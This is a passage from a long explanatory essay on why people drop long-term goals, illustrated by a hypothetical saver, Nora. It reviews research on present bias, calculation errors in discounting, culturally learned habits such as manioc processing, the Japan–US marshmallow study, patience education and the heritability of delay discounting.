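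Whether Nora goes away for the weekend depends on which of these estimates applies to her. At the 2025 figure for money, 0.938, she would break her resolution only for a weekend worth between about 5.6 and 6, so she would not go for one worth 5. At the figure for other rewards, 0.750, the range is 4.5 to 6, so she would go. The second figure is probably the better guide, because a weekend away is something she consumes. But its confidence interval includes values above 0.83, at which she would stay home and save.

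An earlier experiment, published in 2022, did not find milder reversals for money than for food. Cheung, Tymula and Wang asked 697 low-income Chinese high school students to divide both money and food between dates, in advance and again on the day. On the day, the students allocated 4.2% more food and 7% more money to the sooner date than they had in advance. Cheung, Tymula and Wang suggest that other careful studies may have missed present bias for money because their participants were better off and had few self-control problems. Another possibility is that students with little cash spend it quickly, which would make money much more like food.

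The "present" in present bias also seems to be short. Among the studies of money that Imai and colleagues collected, those that paid the immediate reward before participants left the session found more bias than those that promised it by the end of the day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours reduced present bias substantially. If that holds for Nora, she is most likely to break her resolution when she can have the pleasure within minutes. A weekend she has to book three weeks ahead should hardly tempt her, but the sofa may be a greater threat if the shop delivers it the same day.

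### Errors of calculation

Many estimates of β come from asking people about many different delays on a single day, rather than asking them twice. People typically want a lot of compensation for waiting the first month and much less for each month after that, which is called the hyperbolic pattern. If it reflects what people want, it implies reversals, because people will want more compensation for the same wait once it is about to start.

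Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether the pattern reflects what people want at all. In the ordinary version of their task, participants said how much money today would be as good as, say, $50 in 12 months. In the other version, they valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking took off 4%, and they knew that any money would arrive at once. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, whatever a participant's preferences, and anyone who gives another answer loses money on average.

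People erred systematically, undervaluing sums that shrank a few times and overvaluing sums that shrank many times. When the researchers converted the answers into yearly rates of impatience, the rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional "year" of shrinking, compared with 5.6 points for real delays. The pattern was therefore 86% as strong in a task that involved no time. The 500 participants did both versions, and those who valued shrunken sums less also tended to value delayed sums less (the correlation was 0.34).

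The researchers then fitted Laibson's model to the shrinking task and got β = 0.85. A reader who didn't know how the task worked would take that for strong present bias. The fit recovered the correct δ of 0.96, so nearly all of the error was in β.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. The researchers asked a separate group of 645 people how sure they were of each answer, and gave them some questions twice. Participants expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and 60% of the repeated decisions differed from the first attempt. Where a participant had no doubts and gave the same answer both times, the fall in impatience was only a tenth as strong as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the fall. That figure may be slightly too high, since people who are sure of their answers may differ in other ways from people who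 are not. But the researchers also made the task harder by writing $40 as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" and allowing only 25 seconds. Doubts increased and the fall in impatience grew stronger, which a difference between types of people can't explain.

Bad arithmetic also produces circular preferences. People demand more total compensation for two separate six-month waits than for one wait of a year. A person might be indifferent between $40 now and $46 in six months, and between $46 in six months and $53 in a year, but also between $40 now and $50 in a year. Like Jay's preferences among the three jobs, these answers fit no consistent set of values. Enke and colleagues found circular preferences only among people who doubted their answers, and found them just as often in the shrinking task as with real delays.

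None of this eliminates reversals. To test for them, the researchers compared a choice between today and some months from now with the same choice moved four to six months into the future. The wait is equally long in both, so trouble with long waits should affect both equally. When both dates were later, yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts. In the shrinking task, the corresponding change was in the opposite direction. The fall in impatience was no larger in people who doubted their answers, and harder sums did not increase it.

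Calculation errors seem to account for roughly nine-tenths of the fall in impatience with delay, but for none of the reversals that this more careful test detects. Many published estimates mix the two. The Prague thesis found that studies which vary the date of the sooner reward tend to report less present bias, as one would expect if the other studies' estimates include some calculation errors. Enke and colleagues note that choices about food or work are no simpler than choices about money, so the figure of 0.750 for other rewards may also reflect some errors, though nobody yet knows how much.

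Advice seems to help with this kind of mistake. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Such advice would not help Nora if she knows the figures and still changes her mind on the 27th.

### Rewards that may never come

A person might sensibly discount the future because it is uncertain. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains how this works. If a promised reward has only a 60% chance of still being there when the time comes, it is worth 60% of what it would be worth if it were certain. If the risk of losing it is the same every year, the chance of getting it shrinks by the same proportion every year, which produces exponential discounting.

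The biologist Peter Sozou added in 1998 that people usually don't know how great the danger is. Call the danger per year λ. For a known λ, the chance that the reward survives a wait of τ is e^(−λτ). Suppose the person thinks low dangers are likelier than high ones, and that their probabilities for λ fall off exponentially around an average of k. Averaging the chance of survival over all the possible values of λ gives

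1 / (1 + kτ)

This is the standard hyperbolic curve. With k = 1, the reward has a 1/2 chance of surviving one year and a 1/3 chance of surviving two. The first year removes half of its value, but the second removes only a third of what remains, because a reward that has survived the first year is probably one of the safer ones.

Sozou's argument doesn't show that reversals can be rational. Suppose Nora's employer offers her a bonus of $1,000 in one year or $1,600 in two, and she fears that the firm will go bust. With k = 1, she puts its chance of lasting one year at 1/2 and two years at 1/3. The first offer is then worth $500 to her and the second about $533, so she plans to wait. A year later the firm is still there. If she starts the calculation afresh, she compares $1,000 now with half of $1,600, which is $800, and takes the money. But this ignores the firm's survival, which is evidence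 that it is sounder than she feared. Its chance of lasting another year is now 1/3 divided by 1/2, or two-thirds, so the larger bonus is worth about $1,067 and she should still wait.

A person who learns properly from what happens will therefore show the hyperbolic curve but never reverse a choice because of it. Sozou's argument predicts reversals only if the person also fails to learn properly, and that mistake is then most of the explanation.

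Uncertainty about payment also explains little in the experiments. Enke and colleagues told one group to assume that all payments were certain. They gave another group food delivery vouchers that appeared in participants' accounts within hours, even if the vouchers couldn't be used until later, so a later voucher was no riskier than an earlier one. Both groups still showed the effect of moving the two dates back. Imai and colleagues regard doubt about payment as a minor factor that most experimenters have handled well, for instance by giving participants a business card and telling them to get in touch if the money didn't arrive. In some of their comparisons, studies that dealt with this doubt found slightly more present bias than studies that ignored it, whereas they should have found less if distrust caused the bias. But this result depended on what else Imai and colleagues controlled for,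 so it is weak evidence.

Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, first two days before the working day and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the decision was certain than when it was risky. This is puzzling because someone who just multiplies each outcome by its probability should divide the work the same way whether or not a risk applies to the whole decision. The result suggests that people give extra weight to immediate outcomes only when those outcomes are also certain, which Sozou's account doesn't predict. It also suggests that experiments which draw lots to decide which choice counts have underestimated present bias.

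Doubt about delivery therefore accounts for very little of the reversals in careful experiments. It may account for more outside the laboratory, because nobody can guarantee Nora what houses will cost. If she doubts that any deposit she can save will be enough by the time she has saved it, she has a good reason to save less, but not to resolve to save every month and then not do it.

### A wrong picture of the world

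Byrnes also blamed people's flawed picture of the world, which is the subject of Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth argues that people value things as they picture them, and that the picture may be wrong or include things that don't exist. Suppose Nora wants a home that nobody can make her leave. She thinks a mortgaged house would be one, but a lender can repossess it. If she finds this out, she may value everything that would help her get the house differently, including the money already in her account.

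Such a change would be a sensible response to news, not a reversal. A wrong picture is a more interesting problem when it is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose Nora always believes that next month will be cheaper than this one. Each month something comes up, such as a wedding or a car repair, and each time it surprises her. She changes her plan every month in response to news, but she could have predicted news of roughly that sort from her last two years of bank statements.

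People whose plans fail only because they misjudge next month will not see the failure coming, whereas people with a present bias may know that they will give in. Cerrone (2026) reports an online experiment that measured both how people divided tedious tasks and how they expected to divide them. Participants chose to do 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and they had predicted that they would do 10% fewer. They foresaw most of their reversal, so mistaken expectations about their own behaviour could explain at most roughly 4 of the 14 points, a little under a third.

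Ordinary bad luck doesn't explain much of the rest. In an experiment like that of Augenblick and colleagues, some participants will have learned between the two decisions that they had less spare time than they thought, and others that they had more. Such news should lead some people to put off work and others to do it sooner, so the effects should roughly cancel out. It would shift the average only if people tended to be wrong in the same direction, as Nora is about next month. Bodily states such as hunger can also shift a choice without any news.

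Laboratory experiments are poorly suited to finding Byrnes's kind of error, though, because participants have already tried the tasks and know when they will do them and what they will get. The tasks lack almost everything that a person might misunderstand about a house, a career or a marriage. The finding that error explains at most a third of reversals comes from half an hour of dull work, so we can't use it to estimate the share for goals that a person has never experienced.

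### From weeks to decades

Most of these experiments cover short periods. Among studies that used the divided-budget method, the median longest delay was about a month, though at least one study went up to twenty years. Enke and colleagues asked about delays of up to seven years with hypothetical money, but only up to a year with real vouchers.

Discount rates measured in the laboratory give absurd results when applied over a working life. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combined experimental estimates of how fast people discount and found a corrected average of 33% a year. At that rate, $100,000 in thirty years is worth about $19 today. Few people who discounted the future that steeply would pay anything into a pension unless forced to, yet many people save for old age. Either they discount distant decades much less than the experiments suggest, or they save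 for reasons that have little to do with discounting.

Present bias can disrupt a distant goal repeatedly, which a single experiment doesn't show. In Laibson's model, β reduces the value of a house next year and a house in twenty years by the same proportion, so it does not make people neglect the far future in particular. But a distant goal gives them many more chances to give in. Suppose Nora chooses between saving and spending sixty times, each choice is like the one in the table, and the pleasures on offer are spread evenly between 0 and 6. In advance she would plan to save every time. With β at 0.938 she would break her plan about four times, and with β at 0.750 about fifteen times. Four lapses would delay the house by a few months and fifteen by more than a year, by which time she may have begun to wonder whether she wants it.

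## Goals and habits learned from other people

Present bias can explain why Nora drops a plan she believes in, but not where she got the plan, or why monthly weekends away seem normal to her. The cultural explanation starts from those questions. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. People take on views about what is worth having or doing from others, without working out how those things serve their own ends.
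2. Ideas spread for many reasons, and helping the people who hold them is only one.
3. The views people take on in this way affect what they do.

If all three are true of an idea, it can lead people to act against their own goals. We can't tell from the argument how often this happens. Nora has probably absorbed thousands of opinions without checking them, and most either help her or never affect her savings.

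### Whom people copy

Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that when choosing whom to copy, people pay most attention to the successful, prestigious and healthy members of their community. The Scholar's Stage blog essay *Tradition is smarter than you are* quotes the book at length. If Henrich is right and Nora copies the friends who are doing best, she should pick up more good habits than bad ones.

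But Nora is choosing between people, and she can't easily tell which of their habits made them successful. Suppose her most successful friend owns a flat and goes away for a weekend every month. If the friend's parents paid the deposit and nobody told Nora, she will see only the flat and the weekends away.

Copying successful people can itself be a mistake. Henrich describes the Kantu, rice farmers in Kalimantan, Indonesia, who copy the planting choices of successful households. When one household has a good harvest somewhere, many others want to plant there the next year. The anthropologist Michael Dove thinks this makes their choice of plots too risky.

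Children also consider who belongs to their group when they choose whom to copy. Yanaoka, Michaelson, Guild and colleagues (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, cite an experiment in which children were more likely to wait for a larger reward if they believed that their own group had waited and another group had not than if they believed the reverse. Copying their group in this way does not test whether waiting is a good idea.

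People often can't say what a copied practice is for. Henrich asked women in Fiji which fish they avoided while pregnant or breastfeeding, and their answers agreed closely. When he asked why, many said they didn't know or that it was the custom. Some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin, or that moray eel would give it smelly joints. Henrich thought the women who gave reasons were making them up because he had asked. He said educated Westerners give reasons more readily because they have been trained to. Nora could probably explain at once why she needs her weekends away, but her explanation wouldn't be good evidence that she had ever thought about it.

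So people are choosy about whom they copy, but they can be choosy in this way without checking what they copy.

### How a useless idea can spread

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth compared memes to a virus. Simple arithmetic can show how an idea could spread without helping anyone.

If, in a typical year, every ten people who believe in monthly weekends away persuade three others, and one of the ten gives up the belief, the number of believers grows by 20% a year. The belief's benefits and harms affect this growth only if they change how persuasive believers are or how likely they are to give it up.

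People usually give up an idea if it causes quick and obvious harm. If the harm takes years, or seems to come from something else, they may keep the idea and go on recommending it. This is a particular problem for distant goals. Nora will find out next week whether a new restaurant is good, but she won't find out for a decade whether her friends were right about housing.

The argument shows only that harmful ideas can spread. The same slow feedback can also be a reason to trust what other people do.

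### Manioc

Henrich's main example of this is manioc, or cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties contain substances that release cyanide. Badly prepared manioc can cause vomiting and diarrhoea soon after a meal, while smaller doses of cyanide can cause goitre and nerve damage over many years.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

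Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who drops any processing step that seems unnecessary. The shorter process still removes the bitter taste, nobody in her family gets sick, and she has more time for her children. Years later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. She is unlikely to work out why, because she has hardly ever seen the disease, which the traditional method prevents, and her family ate the new food for years without any visible effect.

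Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, collected rough figures for how much cyanide some common methods remove. Peeling removes about 50% of what is there, soaking for a day removes 31% of the remainder, and boiling for 25 minutes removes 45% of what is then left. They assumed that grating removes nothing by itself but raises the figure for soaking to 41%. Multiplying these together gives:

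| Preparation | Cyanide left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Boiling | 55% |
| Peeling and boiling | 28% |
| Peeling, soaking and boiling | 19% |
| Peeling, grating, soaking and boiling | 16% |

Fogarty and Hoyle chose the figures for illustration, and the Tukanoan method is different. But the figure for boiling is consistent with *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a European food-safety review that reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half the cyanide.

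The figures also show why the order of discovery matters. Someone could add the four steps one at a time in 24 different orders. In 12 of these, grating comes before soaking, so the person would do a lot of grating for no benefit and might well stop. In the other 12, every new step helps. Someone who could measure cyanide would have a good chance of finding the full method, but the Tukanoans could only taste bitterness and notice illness.

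In the early seventeenth century, the Portuguese took manioc, also called cassava, to West Africa without the methods for preparing it safely. The crop spread quickly because it is easy to plant and grows well in poor soil. Some African groups have since developed effective methods, but Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers link a diet of bitter cassava to konzo, a disease that suddenly paralyses the legs. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* reports that even healthy schoolchildren in the affected areas have cognitive impairments compared with children elsewhere.

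Manioc therefore supports both sides of the argument. The Tukanoan method protects people from a danger they don't understand. But the crop spread through Africa because its benefits were obvious within a season, while the harm took years to appear. Nora's friends may spread their weekend habits in the same way, because people see their photographs but not their savings accounts.

### Do the Tukanoans follow tradition blindly?

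Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that manioc processing shows much about blind faith. The steps that take the most effort have obvious results, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final step only requires waiting. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether waiting changes the taste. Dufour replied that fermentation gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread.

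If so, a Tukanoan mother who skipped the waiting would notice the result at dinner. That would give her a reason to wait as her ancestors did, even if she didn't trust them about cyanide.

Mercier and Morin admit that this doesn't settle the matter, since the Tukanoans might have started waiting because others did and only later come to like the result. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from several cultures to see whether outsiders also prefer the fermented one. Until someone does this, the manioc case is good evidence that traditions can contain knowledge their followers lack, but much weaker evidence that people follow them on faith.

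A reader replied with a passage by the physician Hans Rosling about an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, and farmers sold all they had. They came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields. Mercier answered that these people probably had acute poisoning, which is easier to trace than the slow kind. Their case also shows that knowing a sound tradition may not be enough to protect people when they are hungry.

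### Good advice for the wrong reasons

Some traditions may work because people misunderstand them. The Kantu choose where to plant partly by which birds appear, where they appear and how they call. This makes the choice effectively random, which keeps everyone from choosing sites based on last year's best harvest. The practice spread with rice growing from the seventeenth century. It is missing or less developed among local foragers, and among farmers who irrigate their fields and so need it less. This pattern fits Henrich's view that the practice helps, although nobody designed it. If the Kantu learned that the birds can't predict a harvest, they would probably stop watching them and lose the benefit.

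A Kantu farmer who values a site because of a birdcall is wrong about why the site is good, but the value may still be close to correct when averaged over a lifetime of harvests. A value can therefore be good even if the person who holds it has never traced its source, so showing that Nora never checked hers is not enough to support the cultural explanation.

Traditions also need time to adjust. The Scholar's Stage points out that societies now change so much in two or three generations that customs which suited the grandparents may not suit the grandchildren. It also notes that some customs never helped anyone and survived by chance, and that we have no good way to tell these from the useful ones. If Nora's parents told her that rent is money wasted, that may have been true when they bought their house but not be true now.

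### When a borrowed value becomes an end

Even if Nora did pick up the habit of weekend trips from her friends, and the trips are why she isn't saving, she may not be making a mistake. Perhaps she first went because everyone else did, and now loves being away for its own sake. In that case her final ends have changed and her spending serves them, so she is no more incoherent than someone who moves to a new country and comes to love its music.

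Manioc bread may have the same history. If the Tukanoans first waited out of custom and then came to prefer the taste, a woman who waits today gets something she wants.

As the formal test showed, we can't tell from Nora's choices alone whether she has made a mistake or has a new end. We could learn more by breaking the supposed link between means and end. Someone who eats broccoli only for their health should lose interest if convinced that it does nothing for their health. If Nora goes away only to stay close to her friends, a weekly dinner at someone's flat should do nearly as well. If she turns down the dinners and goes away alone, she probably wants the travel itself.

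Her response when a reason fails is also evidence of why she went. Suppose she says the trips help her work, then sees from her own records that she gets less done in the weeks after them. If she immediately says they keep her healthy instead, probably neither reason was why she went.

Habit makes this harder, because a person can keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped valuing it as a means or as an end. People usually don't want to lose their final ends but are often glad to lose a habit, so one could ask Nora whether she would be glad if the weekends stopped appealing to her. A yes wouldn't settle the question, since she may say it only because her parents taught her that thrift is admirable. Both values would then be borrowed, and somebody would still have to decide which is really hers.

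### Is planning itself learned from others?

In the cultural explanation so far, Nora is a planner with some bad information. A much stronger version is that people have no general ability to plan for the distant future, and that their apparent planning is a collection of separate habits, each learned from other people.

Byrnes illustrates foresight with someone who thinks of a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and decides to order one. On the ordinary account, this person understands enough about how the world works to see that ordering now will lead to eating cake next week, and orders for that reason. On the stronger cultural view, the person vividly imagines only the eating. The rest is a learned routine for people who want cake, along with a story about how orders lead to deliveries. Someone else may like cake just as much but never think of ordering food a week ahead, because they never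 learned the routine.

Many students near the end of school, for example, start comparing universities because everyone in their class is doing it, or because they want to be the sort of person who does. This looks like planning a career, but they may never have considered anything else.

One argument for this view is that it's hard to see how a person could learn to plan from rewards alone. When someone orders a cake a week ahead, they do thousands of other things before eating it. It's unclear how the pleasure of eating it would strengthen the habit of ordering, rather than the habit of doing whatever they did that morning. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Copying avoids it because the learner gets the whole routine from someone else.

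The view also explains why people look like planners. Some routines happened to have useful results, the people who followed them gained success and then status, and others copied what they did. The founder of a start-up, for example, takes on a role that includes a story about pursuing a goal and habits such as working hard and asking for help. On this view, a species as clever as ours that didn't care about approval would become very good at meeting its immediate needs but would never develop long-term planning.

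If this is right, incoherence needs no special explanation, because a person who learned one routine for careers and another for holidays has no reason to expect both to serve the same goal.

But the evidence for this view is mostly introspection, and several things would count against it. If the bakery announced that it now needed three weeks' notice, someone following a fixed routine would order at the usual time and be disappointed, whereas someone who understood how the order leads to the cake would order earlier. Most people would surely order earlier. A defender could answer that allowing for delivery times is another learned routine. But if every adjustment counts as another routine, the view becomes nearly impossible to test and amounts to little more than the claim that people learn a lot from each other.

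People can also solve credit assignment by reasoning from facts they learned from others. Someone who has been told that bakeries take orders, and that orders take a week, can work out that they need to order a cake a week ahead, even if nobody has told them to and they have never received one.

New plans are also a problem for the view, because somebody has to be the first to make one. Fogarty and Hoyle stress that people change their technology partly on purpose, by working on separate parts of a problem and combining the results. Henrich's stories of European explorers who starved where local people lived well give the view little support. Intelligence alone did not save the explorers because they lacked knowledge of the local food, but they were able to plan, since they had organised long expeditions. Clear evidence of long-range planning in an animal that learns little from others would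 count heavily against the view.

A weaker version seems more likely to be true. Other people strongly influence which distant goals someone considers and when they start working towards them. A student who applies to university because everyone else does may still plan carefully how to get in.

### Marshmallows and wrapped gifts

The best direct evidence that culture affects waiting comes from a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. The idea for it came by chance when the psychologist Yuko Munakata took her two young children to a school in Kyoto, as she recalls in CU Boulder's *A new take on the 'marshmallow test'*. On the first day they started eating lunch right away, and their classmates quickly told them that nobody eats until everyone has sat down. But the classmates opened presents as soon as they got them, whereas Munakata's children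 were used to waiting until birthdays and Christmas to open theirs.

Yanaoka and colleagues tested whether such customs affect how long children wait. They recruited 144 children aged four and five and analysed the results of 138, of whom 80 lived in Japan and 58 in the United States. They assigned each child at random to one of two treats. One was a marshmallow, and the other was a small wrapped box with a toy inside. The experimenter put the treat in front of the child, promised a second one if the child waited, and left the room for up to 15 minutes. The median waits were:

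| | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.00 minutes | 4.62 minutes |
| United States | 3.66 minutes | 14.54 minutes |

The median wait for marshmallows in Japan was the longest the experiment allowed, so at least half of those children waited the full time and might have waited longer. Yanaoka and colleagues had registered their prediction in advance, and a difference this large between the countries would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002).

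Japanese children seemed more patient than American children when the reward was marshmallows but less patient when it was a gift, so a study that used only one of these rewards would have given a misleading comparison.

### Why one discount rate doesn't fit

Suppose each child has a single discount rate, so that a treat at the end of the wait is worth D times as much as the same treat now. The child should wait if

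D × (value of two treats) > (value of one treat)

If two treats are worth twice as much as one, this is true for both marshmallows and gifts whenever D is above 1/2. Because Yanaoka and colleagues assigned the treats at random, the two groups in each country should have had roughly the same mix of patient and impatient children. A general discount rate could therefore make children in one country wait longer than children in the other for both treats, but it couldn't make the children in each country wait longer for a different treat.

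Someone defending a single discount rate could argue that a second treat is sometimes worth less than the first. For that to explain the results, the drop in value would have to occur mainly among Americans for marshmallows and mainly among the Japanese for gifts.

How much the children liked each treat is a better alternative explanation, but only for half of the result. Yanaoka and colleagues asked the children who had waited for a marshmallow how much they liked opening gifts, and asked the others how much they liked marshmallows. Every American child who rated gifts gave the top score of 5, while the American average for marshmallows was 4.44. If waiting is equally boring in both cases, a child has more reason to put up with it for the treat they like more, which could explain why American children waited longer for gifts. It doesn't explain the Japanese result, because Japanese children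 rated marshmallows at 4.18 and gifts at 3.93, a difference that could easily be chance.

The parents' answers fit the habit explanation. Japanese parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat until everyone has food than American parents did. Japanese children with stronger habits waited longer for the marshmallow (a correlation of 0.57), but the link with waiting for the gift was weak and could be due to chance (0.20). Among American children, the correlations were 0.26 for the marshmallow and 0.03 for the gift, and both could be due to chance.

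The study has several weak points. Yanaoka and colleagues didn't measure habits of waiting to open gifts, so their explanation of the American result relies on what other researchers have written about birthdays and Christmas. The difference between gifts and marshmallows among American children was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with 32 children in one group and 26 in the other. The researchers also expected self-control to matter most where habit doesn't help. Self-control was clearly linked to waiting among the Japanese children who waited for gifts, but the direct test of whether this link differed between the four groups was inconclusive.

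Each child also waited for only one kind of treat, so the study shows that groups of similar children behaved differently, not that the same child is patient about food and impatient about gifts. Other evidence suggests that individuals differ in lasting ways. According to *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, people's scores on standard discounting tasks stay fairly stable for a year or more. Both findings can be true if some people are generally more patient than others and everyone is more patient in situations where they have practiced waiting.

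Fifteen minutes is also a short time. If the Japanese children waited out of habit, they may not have been trying very hard to get the second marshmallow. Their parents and teachers had taught them to wait for others at meals, probably for the sake of manners. The same habit got them a larger reward in a laboratory, which shows that culture can serve a goal nobody had in mind.

### Lessons in patience

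Because no experimenter assigned the children in Kyoto to learn to wait at meals, other differences between Kyoto and Colorado could explain part of the result. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2018) could rule out this kind of explanation because they chose at random which schools would teach patience.

The study took place in third- and fourth-grade classes in 37 state schools in Istanbul. Teachers who had agreed to take part received a day's training and then spent at least two hours a week for about eight weeks on stories and games about the future. In one story, a girl named Zeynep wants a bicycle but keeps seeing other things to buy. She uses a time machine to visit one future in which she saved and another in which she didn't. The children discussed how she would feel in each and built their own time machines.

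Soon afterwards, Alan and Ertac offered the children two small gifts that day or a larger number in a week. Children who had taken the lessons needed an average of 0.82 fewer gifts to agree to wait. When the children later divided five tokens between "today" and a later date, those who had taken the lessons put about 23% fewer on "today". The gap was about 30% when the choices were anonymous, so the children don't seem to have been trying to please anyone.

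The effect also appeared outside the experiments. About 23% of children in the comparison schools got a low behaviour grade, and the lessons reduced the chance of this by about 10 percentage points.

Nearly three years after the first lessons, Alan and Ertac found 63% of the children again in middle school. Those who had taken the lessons still made more patient choices, especially when the wait was two weeks, but the effect was smaller. It lasted mainly among children who had been doing well academically and those whose choices had been consistent over time before the lessons began. In questionnaires, the children who had taken the lessons did not describe themselves as more forward-looking or self-controlled than the others.

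According to a footnote in the working paper, the lessons had no significant effect on whether children's choices were consistent over time, either in elementary school or later. The children became more willing to wait, but no less likely to make one choice when the wait began today and another when it began next week. As the comparison of discount rates showed, a person can be very impatient without ever reversing a plan, and it seems that lessons can make people more patient without making them more coherent.

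Alan and Ertac don't know exactly how the lessons worked. The children may have learned to imagine the future more vividly. They may also have come to admire patience and want to be patient people, in which case the lessons gave them a new preference, to wait for the sake of waiting. The teachers weren't supposed to preach, and in a story about twin sisters, one sister prefers not to wait and doesn't regret it. But a child could easily have noticed that the class admired the patient sister.

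Other attempts to teach patience have been less successful. Kaiser, Menkhoff and Oberrauch (2023), in *Is Patience Malleable via Educational Intervention?*, combined 11 randomised trials and found an average effect of only 0.05 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was about 0.18 in elementary schools and shrank with age, and it seemed to fade after about 20 months. Their own trial in rural Uganda gave people aged 16 to 82 one day of financial training. Fifteen months later, the young people were more patient and saved more, but the adults' patience had not changed. The training did not affect consistency over time either. A German trial by Lührmann and colleagues did find that financial education made young people's choices more consistent, so teaching consistency may be possible, but nobody has shown that it works reliably.

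Nora is an adult, so on this evidence a course in patience would probably do little for her. If the effect of age is general, the course would have helped her more when she was nine.

### Crops and long-term orientation

A culture can reward patience for centuries, far longer than the weeks that lessons last. Galor and Özak (2016) argue in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference* that people whose ancestors lived where crops gave high returns are more patient today.

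In their model, an adult lives for two working periods and can support themselves in two ways. Hunting and gathering brings in R₀ units of food in each period. Planting leaves only 1 unit in the first period but produces R₁ in the second. The model uses logarithms because each extra unit of food gives less satisfaction than the last. A person plants if their discount factor δ is above

ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀)

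If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 8, the threshold is 0.5. If better crops raise R₁ to 32, the threshold falls to 0.25, and some people who would otherwise have been too impatient will plant. In the model, planters become more patient because their patience is rewarded. They can also support more children, to whom they pass on their patience. After many generations, people in a region with better crops are more patient.

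To test this, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories the land in each region could have produced with early farming methods. Countries where potential yields were one standard deviation higher scored about half a standard deviation higher on a modern index of long-term orientation. Yields where a population's ancestors lived mattered more than yields where the population lives now. Among children of immigrants who grew up in the same host country, those whose parents came from high-yield countries were also more oriented to the long term.

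To address the possibility that patient people had moved to good farmland, Galor and Özak used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1500. Europeans in 1400 could not have chosen where to live based on how well maize would later grow there. Regions that gained more from the new crops also ended up more long-term oriented, after adjustment for later migration between countries.

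The immigrant comparison is good evidence that families passed something on, but weaker evidence about what it was. Galor and Özak write of "selection, adaptation and learning processes" working together, and parents give their children genes as well as advice. The comparison can't separate genetic inheritance from learning. An index of long-term orientation also doesn't measure whether a person's choices are consistent with each other.

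### How much is inherited

Researchers usually separate the effects of genes and upbringing by studying twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* explains that if genes affect patience, identical twins should resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. If fraternal twins are also very similar, their shared environment probably matters.

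Let A be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and C the share that comes from the environment twins have in common. In the simplest model,

correlation for identical twins = A + C

correlation for fraternal twins = A/2 + C

If the correlations were 0.6 and 0.4, A would be twice the difference between them, or 0.4, and C would be 0.2. The remaining 0.4 would come from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

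*Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) cites twin studies that attribute 35% to 62% of the variation in delay discounting to genes. This share may rise in the early teens, since *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* cites estimates of 30% at age 12 and 51% at age 14.

Studies that examine DNA directly find a smaller genetic influence than twin studies do. In a sample of 134,935 adults, Thorpe and colleagues could attribute only about 10% of the differences to common genetic variants. Deng, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children*, estimated 20% for children aged nine and ten, but with a wide margin of error. Such studies miss rare variants, which should lower their estimates but may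 not explain the whole gap.

Even if the highest twin estimate is right, culture could explain much of the variation between people. Twin studies also miss some of culture's influence, because they only explain differences within the sample. If every child in a Japanese sample had learned equally well to wait at meals, that lesson would cause no differences between them, and the study wouldn't detect its effect. A genetic share of 50% among Japanese children would therefore be compatible with a purely cultural difference between Japan and the United States.

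Genes can also work through other people. Thorpe and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to steeper discounting overlap strongly with variants linked to less education. Some apparently inherited impatience could come from spending fewer years in school, but impatient people may also leave school earlier.

Culture can evidently supply some of the patience that distant goals require. The strongest evidence is the trial in Istanbul, because it assigned the lessons at random. The evidence that culture disrupts such goals is mostly plausible arguments and cases like manioc in Africa, where people adopted a useful crop without the knowledge they needed to eat it safely. Nora's friends could be making her more patient or disrupting her goals. If they all started saving for house deposits and talked about it every Friday, she would probably save more, whether or not she had ever wanted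 a house.

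## Present pleasure and discomfort

Nora could fail to save even if nobody had ever influenced her, because she enjoys weekends away and finds bank transfers dull. Byrnes offered this explanation alongside Wentworth's. People can act on pleasure in several ways, though, some of which don't interfere with a distant goal.

### Pleasure now, later and before

People may do what feels good now, which is the explanation Byrnes had in mind. For example, Nora might eat a whole packet of biscuits because they taste good, though she knows she will feel sick in an hour.

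People may also choose what they expect will make them feel good later. Nora could save for ten years for this reason if she expects to enjoy the house enough. Someone who cares only about pleasure can still plan patiently, so expected pleasure doesn't in itself distract anyone from a distant goal. But people who predict their feelings badly can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

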